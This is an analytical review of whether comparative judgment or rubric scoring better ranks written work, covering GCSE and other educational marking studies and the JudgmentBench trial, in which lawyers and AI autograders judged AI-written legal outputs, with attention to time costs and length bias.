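No More Marking says Ofqual's study showed that comparison gives the accuracy of double marking in half the time. The published estimates are 12.5 minutes for comparison and 30 for double marking, so the claim understates the time saved. But "showed" is too strong, because the result combines resampled data from one question with an assumed marking time. Holmes and colleagues say their study does not definitively identify any method as more effective.

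### Turning marks into comparisons

Comparative judgment differs from ordinary marking in at least three ways, any of which could explain why it works: judges see two pieces together, many judges see each piece, and a statistical model combines their choices. Benton and Gallacher found a way to separate these effects, using the 150 GCSE English essays on which other researchers had tested adaptive and random pairing. For another project, 17 examiners had marked every essay out of 40.

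Benton and Gallacher took the pairs of essays that the 16 judges in the random-pairing trial had compared, and matched each judge with one of the 17 markers. For each of a judge's pairs, they counted the essay to which the matched marker had given the higher mark as the winner, or picked a winner at random if the marks were equal. They then ran the same statistical model on these pseudo-comparisons as on the real ones.

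The two datasets contained the same pairs, about 13 verdicts per essay and a similar spread of people. But the pseudo-comparisons came from people who had marked each essay by itself with a mark scheme. If seeing two essays together improves judgment, the real comparisons should have predicted the candidates' other results better than the pseudo-comparisons did.

Benton and Gallacher used two such results: the candidates' English coursework, available for 128 of them, and their overall marks in GCSE English Literature, available for 121. In the table, "scaled" marks are adjusted for each marker's mean and standard deviation.

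| Method | Minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with English Literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single marking, raw | 7 | 0.482 | 0.540 |
| Single marking, scaled | 7 | 0.512 | 0.576 |
| Double marking, raw | 14 | 0.556 | 0.620 |
| Double marking, scaled | 14 | 0.577 | 0.646 |
| Comparison, random pairs | 23.5 | 0.572 | 0.611 |
| Pseudo-comparison | 93.8 | 0.562 | 0.650 |
| Mean of 17 markers | 119 | 0.660 | 0.740 |

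The pseudo-comparisons did slightly worse than the real ones on coursework and slightly better on English Literature. Benton and Gallacher concluded that putting two essays side by side does not improve the quality of the judgment. The benefit of comparison comes from the number of judgments and the statistical analysis.

The table shows roughly how much scaling and a second marker each contribute. Comparison beat raw single marking by 0.090 on coursework and 0.071 on English Literature. Scaling a single marker's marks, which takes no marking time, closed a third of the gap on coursework and half of the gap on English Literature. Adding a second marker closed the rest.

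Their conclusion holds for the quality of a single judgment, but the comparative task has an advantage in speed. A marker spent about 7 minutes on each essay and a judge spent 1.75, yet the judges' verdicts were as useful as those derived from marks. Benton and Gallacher allow that the simplicity of the comparative task may make it practical to collect so many judgments.

Comparison then loses this advantage because each verdict records little information. A judge who prefers one essay to another records only that it is better, while a marker who gives them 30 and 18 also records how far apart they are. The pseudo-comparisons also discarded the size of every gap, which makes them useless as a practical method. They used nearly 94 minutes of marking per essay to produce scores no better than 14 minutes of double marking would give. Real comparison took about as long as triple marking but predicted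 about as well as double marking.

The marking time is again an estimate. Software timed the comparisons, but the markers reported their time by ticking a range on a questionnaire, which covered two questions together. Eight of the 17 chose 11 to 20 minutes and six chose 6 to 10. Benton and Gallacher estimated 11 minutes for both questions and about 7 for the essay, though dividing 11 minutes in proportion to the marks available gives 8. An error of that size would not change the conclusion, because double marking would take as long as the comparisons only if marking each essay took almost 12 minutes.

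The small differences in the table are less trustworthy. With 128 candidates, a correlation of 0.57 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.44 to 0.68. The differences between methods are estimated more precisely than that because the methods scored the same essays, but a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 is still too small to justify preferring one method.

Essay length was related to scores in almost the same way under comparison and marking, so the judges' speed did not come from the shortcut of choosing the longer essay. Benton and Gallacher plotted word counts against the scores from comparison, from the 17 markers and from the principal examiner. Very short essays scored badly by every method, and very long ones did no better than those of average length. However, the judges were experienced markers of that exam and presumably brought its standards with them, so the test doesn't show that people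 without such experience would resist the shortcut.

### A quicker way to mark

If comparison is fast because the task is simple, a simpler mark scheme might be just as fast while losing less information. Benton and Gallacher (2018) suggested an intuitive score from 1 to 10, adjusted statistically for each marker's severity. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) tested a similar idea for Cambridge.

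GCSE English examiners normally choose a level for each of two assessment objectives and then a mark within that level. In Walland and Benton's "levels-only" method, they choose only the level, from 0 to 6 for content and organisation and from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy, for a total out of 10. Fifteen experienced markers tried levels-only marking, comparison or both on essays from the June 2019 exam. Each method had its own set of 150 essays, with matching distributions of original marks, so that nobody could speed up by remembering an essay from an earlier task.

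A levels-only mark took 3.1 minutes, and a comparison took 3.7, or 1.8 per essay. Walland and Benton estimated that marking with the full scheme took 8.9 minutes. They used 5,431 exam papers to calculate how much longer examiners took when a candidate had answered the essay question than when the candidate had left it blank. This estimate is much firmer evidence than a questionnaire. Predictive value here means the correlation with the candidates' marks for a similar essay in another paper of the same GCSE.

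| Method | Judgments per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mark scheme | 1 | 149 | not measured | 0.60–0.64 |
| Comparison | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Comparison | 6 | 183 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Comparison | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Comparison | 18.67 | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Levels-only | 1 | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Levels-only | 2 | 104 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
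| Levels-only | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Levels-only | 5 | 261 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

One full marking takes about as long as five comparisons per essay. Based on the figures in the table, five comparisons would have a predictive value of roughly 0.63 or 0.64, compared with 0.64 for the full mark scheme on the same essays. This is close to Ofqual's finding that four or five comparisons are equivalent to one or two markers, but it doesn't show the time saving over double marking.

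Three levels-only marks take about as long as one full mark, and raised predictive value from 0.63 to 0.71 on the same essays, a statistically significant gain. Comparative judgment needed ten judgments per essay and nearly twice the time to reach 0.71. A single levels-only mark predicted about as well as a full mark in roughly a third of the time. Choosing between marks within a level, such as 13 and 14, apparently did little to improve the ranking of candidates.

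Levels-only marking's lead over comparison is less secure. The two methods were used on different essays, so the study had little power to detect a difference between them, and none of the differences in predictive value among the new methods was statistically significant. All the essays came from one exam. The essay used to check predictive value had been scored with a full mark scheme, which could have favoured methods close to marking. However, Walland and Benton report that comparison had the same predictive value in a follow-up where judges scored that essay by comparison too.

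Markers also put packs of ten essays in order. This method had the highest reliability in the study, 0.92, but predicted worst, so reliability alone would have been a poor basis for choosing a method. Its predictive value never rose above 0.64. With each essay in three packs, reliability was 0.80 and predictive value was 0.58, slightly below the 0.60 for ordinary marking of the same essays. A ranked pack of ten implies 45 comparisons, but they are not independent evidence because they all come from one person sorting the pack once.

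The logged times varied widely between judges, from a median of 38 seconds per pair of essays for the fastest to six and a half minutes for the slowest. The two judges who took less than a minute per pair fitted the shared scale better than most of the others. The one judge whom Walland and Benton removed for erratic choices had taken five and a half minutes per pair. Agreeing with other judges doesn't prove that a judge read carefully, but these data don't support a rule that discards fast judges.

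### Other kinds of writing

Outside school exams, one study found some advantage for comparison. *Improving Self-Reflection Assessment Practices*, by Coertjens, Lesterhuis and colleagues, tested both methods on 22 pieces in which Belgian medical students reflected on their clinical placements. With a rubric, a single rater's scores had a reliability of 0.39. The average of two raters reached 0.56 and took about 24 minutes per piece. Eight experienced raters then compared the pieces, and their SSR was 0.55 after 22 minutes per piece and 0.70 after 28 minutes.

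By the pooling formula, the rubric would have needed three or four raters and about 44 minutes to reach 0.70. This suggests that comparison gains more from additional time, at least where rubric scorers agree as little as they did here. But the 12 minutes for each rubric score was the course administrator's estimate. The two raters for each piece also came from different teaching teams, which may have lowered their agreement. And the calculation again compares an SSR with a different kind of reliability.

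An earlier experiment had a better design for this question. Coertjens, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2017), in *Teksten beoordelen met criterialijsten of via paarsgewijze vergelijking*, randomly assigned judges to a rubric or to comparison, which guards against one method getting the better judges. They gave both groups the same 35 texts and tracked the time. They measured reliability by how stable the rank order was, which makes sense for both methods. The two groups took a similar amount of time to reach a stable order.

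Sims, Cox and colleagues (2020), in *Rubric Rating with MFRM versus Randomly Distributed Comparative Judgment*, reached a similar conclusion about essays by learners of English. Novice and experienced raters used both methods, and comparison could match the rubric's reliability, though Sims and colleagues say it does not suit every context. This is useful evidence because the rubric scores also had the benefit of a statistical model, many-facet Rasch measurement (MFRM). However, the team had used fit statistics from earlier ratings to choose the essays. If that removed the essays raters found hardest to agree on, both methods would look more reliable than on an ordinary batch.

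### Preparation and reading time

Nearly all these figures leave out the time spent preparing to judge. Rubric scoring also requires someone to write the rubric and train people to apply it, and Steedle and Ferrara suggest that comparison might save time partly by requiring less training. But Ofqual's examiners spent a full day in training before they compared anything, and senior examiners had already met to draw up the diagram of good historical analysis. For an overseer, the time spent writing a rubric matters little if it will be used to score thousands of AI answers. If there are only five reports on a question that nobody will ask again, writing the rubric may take longer than all the judging, since five reports make only ten pairs.

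Longer work may favor rubric scoring. Benton and Gallacher's judges got through about 300 words a minute, which is close to ordinary reading speed, so they must have spent almost all their time reading. Markers read the same 500-word essays and then spent several more minutes deciding on a mark. Comparison saves those minutes but requires many more readings of each piece. At the judges' speed, reading a 10,000-word AI report once takes 33 minutes, so ten comparisons would require more than five hours of reading per report, unless the judges could rely on their memory of reports they had already seen. Three people could each read the report once in less than two hours in total, plus a few minutes each to choose a coarse score.

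## Do the two methods reward the same qualities in student work?

Comparative judgment and rubric scoring do not reward exactly the same qualities, though they usually rank student work similarly. Part of the disagreement between them is error in the marks, but in a few studies, judges who compared work also gave more weight to explanation and argument than the mark scheme did.

Reliability figures cannot reveal such differences, because judges can agree with one another and still reward the wrong quality. Suppose neat handwriting leads every judge to overrate an essay by 0.4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a neat essay then beats an equally good untidy one about 60% of the time. More comparisons will measure the 0.4 more precisely without removing it, so the standard errors will shrink and the scale separation reliability (SSR) will rise.

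*Challenges in international assessment* (Badham, 2023) describes an International Baccalaureate trial of comparative judgment in which bilingual examiners compared literature essays written in English and Spanish. More than 4,000 judgments produced scores that looked reliable. But the examiners noticed that Spanish essays more often discussed context, such as the author's life, while English essays concentrated on literary devices. Judges who compared essays across languages were therefore partly choosing between two ways of studying literature. Badham and Furlong concluded in *Summative assessments in a multilingual context* that the risk of bias might make the method unsuitable for large-scale use.

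### How closely comparative scores track marks

Researchers often check what comparative judgment rewards by correlating its scores with marks for the same work. The studies reviewed in *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment*, a paper on second-language writing, found correlations from 0.51 to above 0.90. Some of the spread comes from differences in the work being scored. One of the highest figures, 0.92, comes from 30 stories by Australian children aged 6 to 12. A typical 12-year-old writes so much better than a typical 6-year-old that any sensible method will put most of the stories in the same order. Sims and colleagues also found a correlation above 0.90, but the same people produced both sets of scores.

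The correlation was much lower for geography essays. In *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 AS-level answers on how best to manage river floods. The judges used short statements of what matters in geography instead of a mark scheme. The scores from their comparisons correlated at 0.63 with the original marks.

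Unreliable marks could explain much of that. Error in either set of scores pulls a correlation down:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of marks × reliability of comparative scores)

Two markers' marks on a similar geography question correlated at 0.59, and the comparative scores had an SSR of 0.97. If both methods rewarded exactly the same quality, the expected correlation between them would be √(0.59 × 0.97) = 0.76. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.63 by 0.76 gives an estimated true correlation of 0.83. But the study used adaptive pairing, which inflates SSR. If the SSR were 0.80, the expected correlation would fall to 0.69 and the estimate would rise to 0.92. These figures are rough because the 0.59 comes from a different question in another exam session, but they suggest that the judges and markers valued much the same things.

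The number of markers matters for the same reason. *Multiple marking using the levels only method for A level English Literature* gives a reliability of 0.68 for one marker's score and 0.86 for three markers' scores combined. Even a perfectly reliable comparative scale that rewarded the same quality would correlate at only 0.82 with the single scores and 0.93 with the combined ones.

A high correlation is ambiguous too. If markers and judges both like neat handwriting, their scores will agree more closely because of it.

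### Gill's test on pairs of exam scripts

Candidates' results on other papers provide a more independent check. *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks* (Gill, 2022) used 20 sets of comparisons that Cambridge researchers had collected from GCSE and AS exams. For each pair of scripts, Gill noted which one the judge had preferred and which had earned the higher mark in the live exam. He then checked whether the candidate favoured by each method also tended to get higher marks than the other candidate on other papers in the same subject.

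Verdicts based on marks matched candidates' other results better than judges' choices did in 16 of the 20 sets. For one group of GCSE English Language scripts, the verdicts from marks correlated at 0.66 with the difference in the candidates' other results, while the judges' choices correlated at 0.57. In maths, marks were only slightly ahead (0.59 against 0.56). Comparison did better in English Literature (0.45 against 0.38) and in all three sets from one AS geography paper. The 20 sets come from only ten judging exercises, some of which Gill split by exam session, so they are weaker evidence than 20 separate exercises would be. Marks did better in eight of the ten.

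Gill offers two explanations. Judges may reward different skills from markers, and those skills may be less closely related to results on other papers. Or a quick overall choice may be less accurate than a decision based on two separate markings. Examiners also used mark schemes on the other papers, which would favour marks over comparisons if the two methods reward different skills. The data don't show which explanation is right. Gill suggests testing whether comparisons or marks on one paper better predict comparisons on a related paper. If comparisons do, judges probably reward different skills from markers.

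Gill's result also suggests a limit to the old claim that people compare better than they rate. An earlier study by Gill and Bramley supported the claim, finding that examiners judged scripts better against each other than against a grade. But those examiners had no mark scheme and had to rely on their own idea of the grade. Comparing may well be better than rating by instinct, but it seems to be no better than rating with a mark scheme.

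### Explanation and recall in chemistry

A study at an Irish secondary school shows more directly how the two methods can reward different qualities. McMahon and Jones (2014), in *A comparative judgement approach to teacher assessment*, collected reports by 154 students aged 14 and 15 on an experiment about how well potassium chloride dissolves. Three of the four questions needed short factual answers, and the fourth needed a longer explanation. Five teachers made 1,550 comparisons, each time choosing the report that showed more scientific understanding. Two of them also marked the reports with a rubric, each report once.

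Comparative scores and marks correlated at 0.72. Marks for the long question accounted for 52% of the variance in the comparative scores, and adding the three factual questions raised this only to 60%. The teachers looked at four reports that the two scoring methods rated very differently. Three had moderate to high marks but low comparative scores, because the students had earned most of their marks on the factual questions. One of these students had left the long question blank, and another had apparently described the wrong experiment. The fourth report had a moderate mark but came second out of 154 in the comparisons because its method showed a sound grasp of the science.

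An overseer would probably side with the comparisons on these four. But the rubric's fault was its weighting, which its author could have corrected by giving the long question more points.

McMahon and Jones then had 37 students compare the same reports. The students' SSR was 0.89, slightly above the teachers' 0.87, but the students gave two of the factual questions about as much weight as the explanation. Judges within each group agreed well, but the two groups rewarded different mixes of qualities. Earlier chemistry results correlated about equally with the teachers' scores (0.54) and the students' scores (0.55), so they could not be used to determine which group was right.

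### What judges say and do

When judges are asked what they reward, they mostly name qualities that the task was meant to assess. In one study of essay writing by Lesterhuis and colleagues, 93.5% of judges' comments concerned such qualities. A second study by the same team found four types of judge. One type had a narrow focus, one had a broad focus, one paid particular attention to language, and one paid particular attention to the use of sources. All four cared most about argument and organisation. Lesterhuis and colleagues think a mixture of types makes the scores more valid. A mixture does bring in more points of view, but the weight of each quality then depends on who happens to be judging rather than on a deliberate choice.

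Geography judges also gave relevant reasons. *Testing the validity of judgements about geography essays* (Whitehouse, 2012) found that their notes on candidates' knowledge mostly used the language of the mark scheme and the official objectives. This is limited evidence for comparison, because the judges knew that language from examiner training, marking and teaching materials, which belong to the system that comparison would replace. If a board gave up mark schemes, new judges might no longer share the same standard.

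In *Judges' views on pairwise Comparative Judgement and Rank Ordering*, Walland (2022) questioned the 15 GCSE English examiners who had taken part in Walland and Benton's trial. Each had judged 100 pairs of essays and ranked eight packs of ten. Most said they had followed the assessment objectives. Some also mentioned flair, originality or an ambitious choice of topic, and two admitted that handwriting had influenced them.

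The examiners worked in very different ways. One could often decide after a paragraph or two and worried about going too fast, but reached the same decisions on a second look. Others read the essays several times. Although the instructions told them not to re-mark the essays, some used the mark scheme or a scale of their own to reach a decision, and some gave every essay in a pack a mark before sorting it. Marking also involves comparison. One examiner described thinking back, during ordinary marking, to a script ten scripts earlier and wondering whether its mark had been too generous. Trials of the two methods therefore compare two different mixtures of marking and comparison, which may be one reason why the results are so similar.

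Judges who decide quickly leave the least evidence of their reasons, even when they agree closely with other judges. Sickinger, Pill and Brunfaut, in *Exploring the scoring validity of holistic and dimension-based Comparative Judgements*, asked eight teachers in Austria to think aloud while they compared pupils' English texts. Six read the texts one after the other, often working through content, coherence, grammar and vocabulary in turn. The other two scanned both texts for telling passages. For one pair, a scanner's whole explanation was that the right-hand text was clearly better. The faster scanner judged 28 pairs of short texts in the time the slowest reader needed for six. A year earlier, both scanners had been among the fastest judges and among those who agreed most with the group.

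The reasons judges give may also differ from the real reasons for their choices. Sickinger and colleagues gave the judges a sheet of criteria, and people who have just read a list of good reasons tend to cite them. A judge may prefer an essay for its handwriting without noticing, and then praise its argument.

### The case against criteria, and the reply

Royce Sadler, an Australian assessment researcher, argued in 2009 that criteria fixed in advance cannot capture everything that makes a piece of work good. Assessors notice some qualities only when they read a particular piece. Work can also do well on every criterion and still be mediocre as a whole, or be excellent without standing out on any of them.

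In the geography study, several judges preferred an essay for the depth or complexity of its argument, but the words "argue" and "argument" do not appear in the mark scheme. One of the Austrian judges chose a text with more mistakes because it was "more daring".

Scoring separate criteria also risks the halo effect, where a rater's impression of one quality influences their scores for others. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of the same men for physique, intelligence and leadership were too alike to be independent. Criteria for writing are even harder to keep separate. One of the Austrian judges, comparing texts only on whether they did what the task asked, found that a lack of coherence kept interfering with the comparison. Low scores for both coherence and task fulfilment might be a halo effect, or they might be correct, because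 a muddled text does fail to get its points across. Having different people score each criterion would help distinguish the two, but it would multiply the reading time.

Rubric scores can also bunch at certain marks within each level, whereas comparative scores have no levels. In the GCSE mark scheme that Walland and Benton reproduce, Level 3 for technical accuracy covers 9 to 12 marks and Level 4 covers 13 to 16. Senior markers told them that choosing the exact mark within a level is difficult and slow. If markers respond by falling back on a favourite mark in each level, or by avoiding the marks next to a boundary, candidates of different quality will share a mark, and a small disagreement about the level can move a candidate by several marks.

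The reply to Sadler is that a quality missing from the criteria may be only the judge's taste. "More daring" could describe a real strength or just what one teacher enjoys reading, and a choice made without reasons doesn't show which. With written criteria, markers commit in advance to what counts, and candidates can find out what that is. One of Walland's examiners wanted a mark scheme so that students, teachers and parents could see how to improve, and another doubted that a parent would accept "a gut feeling" as the explanation for a grade.

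In practice, mark schemes only partly limit the influence of markers' personal taste. The geography markers had to combine a general scheme for all essays, a list of relevant knowledge and a set of levels for the question, with little guidance on how the three fitted together. Whitehouse and Pollitt suspect that markers developed their own interpretations. Written justifications also don't always describe how a marker reached the mark. One of Walland's examiners recalled "scrabbling for something from the mark scheme" to justify a mark already given.

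Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different kinds of task. Sadler's matters most where good answers can take forms nobody has foreseen, as with an open research question. Where the requirements are known, as with a drug dose or a legal deadline, unexpected strengths cannot make up for failing to meet them, so a fixed criterion is safer than an overall impression.

### Which biases each method lets in

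| Bias | Comparative judgment | Rubric scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Cancels, because it affects both pieces | Changes the score unless an analyst adjusts for it |
| One judge's unusual taste | Other judges dilute it | Has its full effect if there is only one marker |
| A shared taste for length, handwriting or fluency | Stays in the scores | Can also stay, but readers can check each criterion against the work |
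| Halo effect | Produces no misleading separate scores, but one striking feature can still decide the choice | Makes one impression look like several findings |
| Qualities missing from the criteria | Judges can reward them, whether or not they are relevant | Markers are supposed to ignore them |

Comparison itself cancels only differences in judges' severity. Individual tastes fade because several people judge each piece, and averaging several markers' scores has the same effect. A halo effect can still occur in comparison, as when a judge decides on a whole essay because its first paragraph is excellent. Advocates say comparison resists this effect because judges give no separate scores, but that only keeps false detail out of the results.

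Tastes that judges share are the most serious risk in comparative judgment, because neither extra judges nor misfit statistics will expose them. A rubric with a separate criterion for factual accuracy directs each marker to errors that fluent writing might hide, and someone else can check the score by looking up the facts. A rubric offers less protection when the criterion is vague, such as "convincing". In the GCSE essays that Benton and Gallacher analysed, length was related to results in almost the same way under both methods.

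Judges may also share a bias toward work on easy tasks. *Does comparative judgement of scripts provide an effective means of maintaining standards in mathematics?* describes a long-standing worry that examiners are more impressed by a high score on an easy paper than by an equally good performance on a hard one. An experiment with English literature scripts suggested that this does not always happen. The risk arises whenever judges compare answers to different questions.

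In *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (2022), Chambers and Cunningham examined whether four irrelevant features influenced judges: general appearance, handwriting, spelling and grammar, and missing answers. Judges who thought aloud mostly attended to relevant qualities, but handwriting and missing answers had some influence. A mark scheme gives zero for both a blank and a wrong answer, whereas a judge who sees the whole script may treat the blank more harshly. Thinking aloud can reveal only the influences that judges notice. A stronger test is to change one feature, for instance by copying out the same essay in neat and untidy handwriting, and see whether the score changes. This test works for both methods and doesn't require agreement on which essay is better.

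## What happens when experts judge AI work by both methods?

In JudgmentBench, practising lawyers judged AI-written legal work by both methods. Their comparisons matched the intended order of quality more often than their rubric scores did, and each comparison took less than half as long as scoring with a rubric. However, much of the advantage in matching that order was associated with the length of the outputs, and neither method reliably recovered the order from a single judgment.

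Yang and colleagues took 30 tasks from a private benchmark built by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. One task is to write an indemnification clause that is more favourable to the client, and another is to write questions for potential jurors. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task, with 2 to 26 criteria. The rubrics award points for structure, style and substance and deduct them for faults such as invented material.

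Legal memos have no answer key, so the team built differences in quality into the outputs. It told Claude Opus 4.6 to write each output at one level (excellent, good or intermediate) across six dimensions: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. The model wrote 50 responses to each task at each level. To check the levels, the team had GPT-5.4 compare outputs from neighbouring levels. It chose the higher level 69% of the time for excellent against good and 67% of the time for good against intermediate. The team rejected methods that made the levels easier to tell apart because they might have made comparison look too easy. The "intended order" is the order the prompts asked for, so an output from the "good" prompt may sometimes be better than one from the "excellent" prompt.

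The 51 lawyers had between 3 and 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. Eleven came from two large law firms and 40 through Snorkel AI, a data company. Each lawyer alternated between the methods. On one task, the lawyer scored three outputs, one from each level, against the rubric. On the next, the lawyer compared all three pairs of outputs, with no ties allowed. No lawyer judged any task by both methods, so the trial shows how a pool of lawyers performs with each method but can't show whether one lawyer's scores contradict that lawyer's own choices. An abstract that Yang and colleagues published in May 2026 nevertheless describes the judgments as coming from the same experts on the same items.

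| | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Median time for one judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |
| One lawyer puts the higher level first | 66.9% of pairs | 54.2% of pairs |
| Pooled judgments put good above intermediate | 93% of tasks | 60% of tasks |
| Pooled judgments put excellent above good | 83% of tasks | 53% of tasks |
| Pooled judgments put excellent above intermediate | 97% of tasks | 57% of tasks |
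| Rank correlation of pooled judgments with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |

### Why one gap looks so much larger than the other

Comparison's advantage over rubrics is much smaller in the percentages (66.9% against 54.2%) than in the correlations (0.908 against 0.150), which suggest that rubrics hardly work at all. The difference in percentages is 12.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 18.6. Both pairs of figures come from the same judgments, but the percentages describe one lawyer's verdict on one pair of outputs, while the correlations describe the order the team obtained by combining many lawyers' verdicts on a task.

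Combining verdicts makes a small individual advantage much larger. The 1,530 comparisons cover 30 tasks with three pairs of levels each, an average of 17 comparisons per pair. If each of 17 independent lawyers has a 66.9% chance of choosing the higher level, the majority will choose it about 93% of the time. If each has a 54.2% chance, the majority will choose it only about 64% of the time. The correlation exaggerates the contrast further because each task has only three levels to put in order. A task scores 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped and −1 if the order is reversed, and random orders would average zero.

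The rubrics did slightly worse than this calculation predicts. The higher level got the higher pooled score in 53% to 60% of tasks, and with only 30 tasks, none of those figures differs reliably from chance. If a rubric gives the three levels nearly the same points on average, pooling scores from a hundred lawyers will still leave the levels nearly tied.

Which figure matters depends on how many judgments an overseer will have. A developer who collects 17 comparisons for each pair can expect a good ranking, but a law firm that asks one lawyer which of two drafts is better should expect the answer to match the intended order about two-thirds of the time. Two lawyers judging the same task and pair of levels agreed only 55.3% of the time, although they usually saw different versions of the outputs. Independent judges who are each right 66.9% of the time would agree about as often, since both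 would be right 45% of the time and both wrong 11%.

### Why the rubrics barely separated the levels

The lawyers' scores covered the whole range, but the variation had little to do with the output's quality level. Yang and colleagues compared the points that outputs from different levels earned on each criterion and found a tie about three-quarters of the time. When they compared an excellent output with a good one, the excellent output earned more points 13.3% of the time and fewer 11.1% of the time.

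The content of the rubrics suggests a reason. The team examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and matched 67 to the six dimensions of quality, mostly to completeness. If a criterion awards a point for mentioning a certain deadline, a plain memo and a subtle one can both earn it. Such a rubric may work well for checking required content but poorly for ranking three memos that all contain it. The result is evidence against using these rubrics for ranking, though a rubric with levels for depth of analysis might have done better.

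The gap between the methods also varied with experience. Among lawyers with 4 to 7 years in practice, comparison led by 18.7 percentage points on individual pairs. Among those with 20 years or more, it led by only 5 points, because their comparisons matched the intended order just 55.7% of the time. The most senior group had only seven lawyers, so the smaller gap may be due to chance. It could also mean that senior lawyers don't share the idea of excellence in the prompt, or that they care less about length.

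### The length test

Better outputs in JudgmentBench were almost always longer. Excellent outputs were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones, and a judge who always picked the longer output would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of the comparisons. The lawyers matched it in 66.9%, so they were clearly not always picking the longer output. But they might still have given length some weight, and the original comparisons cannot show how much.

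Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge again with the length difference reversed. They kept the excellent output and had the model rewrite the intermediate one, still prompting for intermediate quality, so that it was longer than the excellent one by as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent output had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the rewrite would have about 3,000. Over 300 matched comparisons, the excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

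A simple model divides the original advantage into a part that goes with length, L, and a part that does not, Q. Both are measured in percentage points above or below an even chance. Being longer adds L to the excellent output's win rate, and being shorter subtracts the same amount:

before the reversal: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after the reversal: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 2L = 26.6, so L is 13.3 points. Adding the two lines gives 2Q = 14.0, so Q is 7.0 points. Length therefore accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3-point advantage over an even chance, or about 66%. The estimate is imprecise because only 12 people made the judgments. The 95% confidence interval for the share not associated with length runs from about 6% to 57%.

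This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased towards length. A longer memo can be better because it covers an exception or explains a risk that the shorter one leaves out, and a lawyer who prefers it for that reason is responding to its quality. The rewriting may also have changed more than the length. An AI with 3,000 words to fill instead of 1,000 may add useful analysis, which the symmetric model would count as an effect of length. It may also add padding that annoys the reader, which would make the estimate too low. A cleaner test of bias would lengthen a memo without adding legal content.

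Two other results suggest that length was not the only influence on the judgments. In the original data, the higher level won about as often in the quarter of comparisons with the smallest length gaps (64.0%) as in the quarter with the largest (65.7%). After the reversal, the excellent output was shorter but still won 43.7% of the time. A preference for length alone would have cut its win rate to 29.7%.

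The test does weaken the case for comparison over rubrics. Under the model, the excellent output would win 57.0% of comparisons with length balanced, not far above the rubrics' 54.2%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first covers only pairs with an excellent output and the second still includes any help the rubrics got from length. The returning lawyers made only comparisons, so the test can't show whether rubric scores would have been any less affected by length.

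### Speed, style and the autograders

The lawyers' speed also suggests that they did not read everything closely. At 300 words a minute, roughly the pace of the examiners in the GCSE study, a lawyer could read about 580 words in 1.92 minutes. The median difference in length between the two outputs in a pair was about 595 words, so in a typical comparison a lawyer did not have time to read even the extra words in the longer output. Memory explains part of this, since each output appeared in two of a lawyer's three comparisons. The lawyers probably also skimmed, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts such as favouring the longer output may have saved time.

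They describe other limits too. Real legal work is often strong in one respect and weak in another, whereas the prompts raised or lowered quality on all six dimensions together. The prompts may also have left stylistic traces that a lawyer could notice without assessing the law. All the tasks came from one benchmark of American commercial practice, which leaves out criminal, family and immigration law.

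To check the first of these limits, the team produced outputs with mixed profiles and had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs. The model ranked the intended output first in 58% of comparisons and 45% of rubric scorings, a gap similar to that on the original outputs. Nobody has repeated this check with human judges.

Comparison also beat rubric scoring for all eight models that the team used as autograders on the main set. GPT-5.4 chose the higher level in 59.9% of comparisons, but its rubric scores put the higher level first in only 42.7% of pairs, which is worse than chance. This was largely because of deductions. Excellent outputs earned more points for wanted content than intermediate ones on average (10.3 versus 9.4), but they also lost more in deductions (3.0 versus 1.9), so their totals were slightly lower. When the team ignored deductions, GPT-5.4's pooled scores put excellent above intermediate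 in 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Ignoring deductions made little difference to the lawyers' results.

Claude Opus 4.8 matched the intended order in 89.0% of comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did. This doesn't show that it judges legal work better, because always picking the longer output would have matched that order even more often, and autograders are known to respond to distractors.

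### What comparison costs

The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, 41% as long as the median rubric score, which took 4.73 minutes. Each comparison covers two outputs, so it takes 0.96 minutes per output. If each output appears in more than about 4.9 comparisons (4.73 / 0.96), comparison takes longer than scoring every output once, not counting the time needed to write the rubric.

With three outputs, as in JudgmentBench, one judge can compare every pair in about 6 minutes or score every output in about 14. Comparison is clearly cheaper there, because each output appears in only two comparisons. For 100 outputs on one task, the sums look different:

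| Plan for 100 outputs | Judgments | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| One rubric score per output | 100 | 7.9 |
| Five comparisons per output | 250 | 8.0 |
| Two rubric scores per output | 200 | 15.8 |
| Ten comparisons per output | 500 | 16.0 |

Kinnear, Jones and Davies found that ten comparisons per piece are generally enough. At that rate, comparison takes about as long as scoring everything twice. But writing a rubric also takes time. If writing and checking one took two hours, ten comparisons per output would be faster for up to about 25 outputs, and the rubric would be faster beyond that.

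These totals count the time spent judging but not how good the resulting order is. In JudgmentBench, pooling rubric scores barely improved the order, so collecting more of them would not have helped much. The hours are also probably too low. The recorded time averages about 4.8 minutes per judgment across both methods, which is higher than either method's median because some judgments took far longer than usual. Judges in a batch of 100 would also mostly be reading outputs for the first time, without the help of having just seen the same three.

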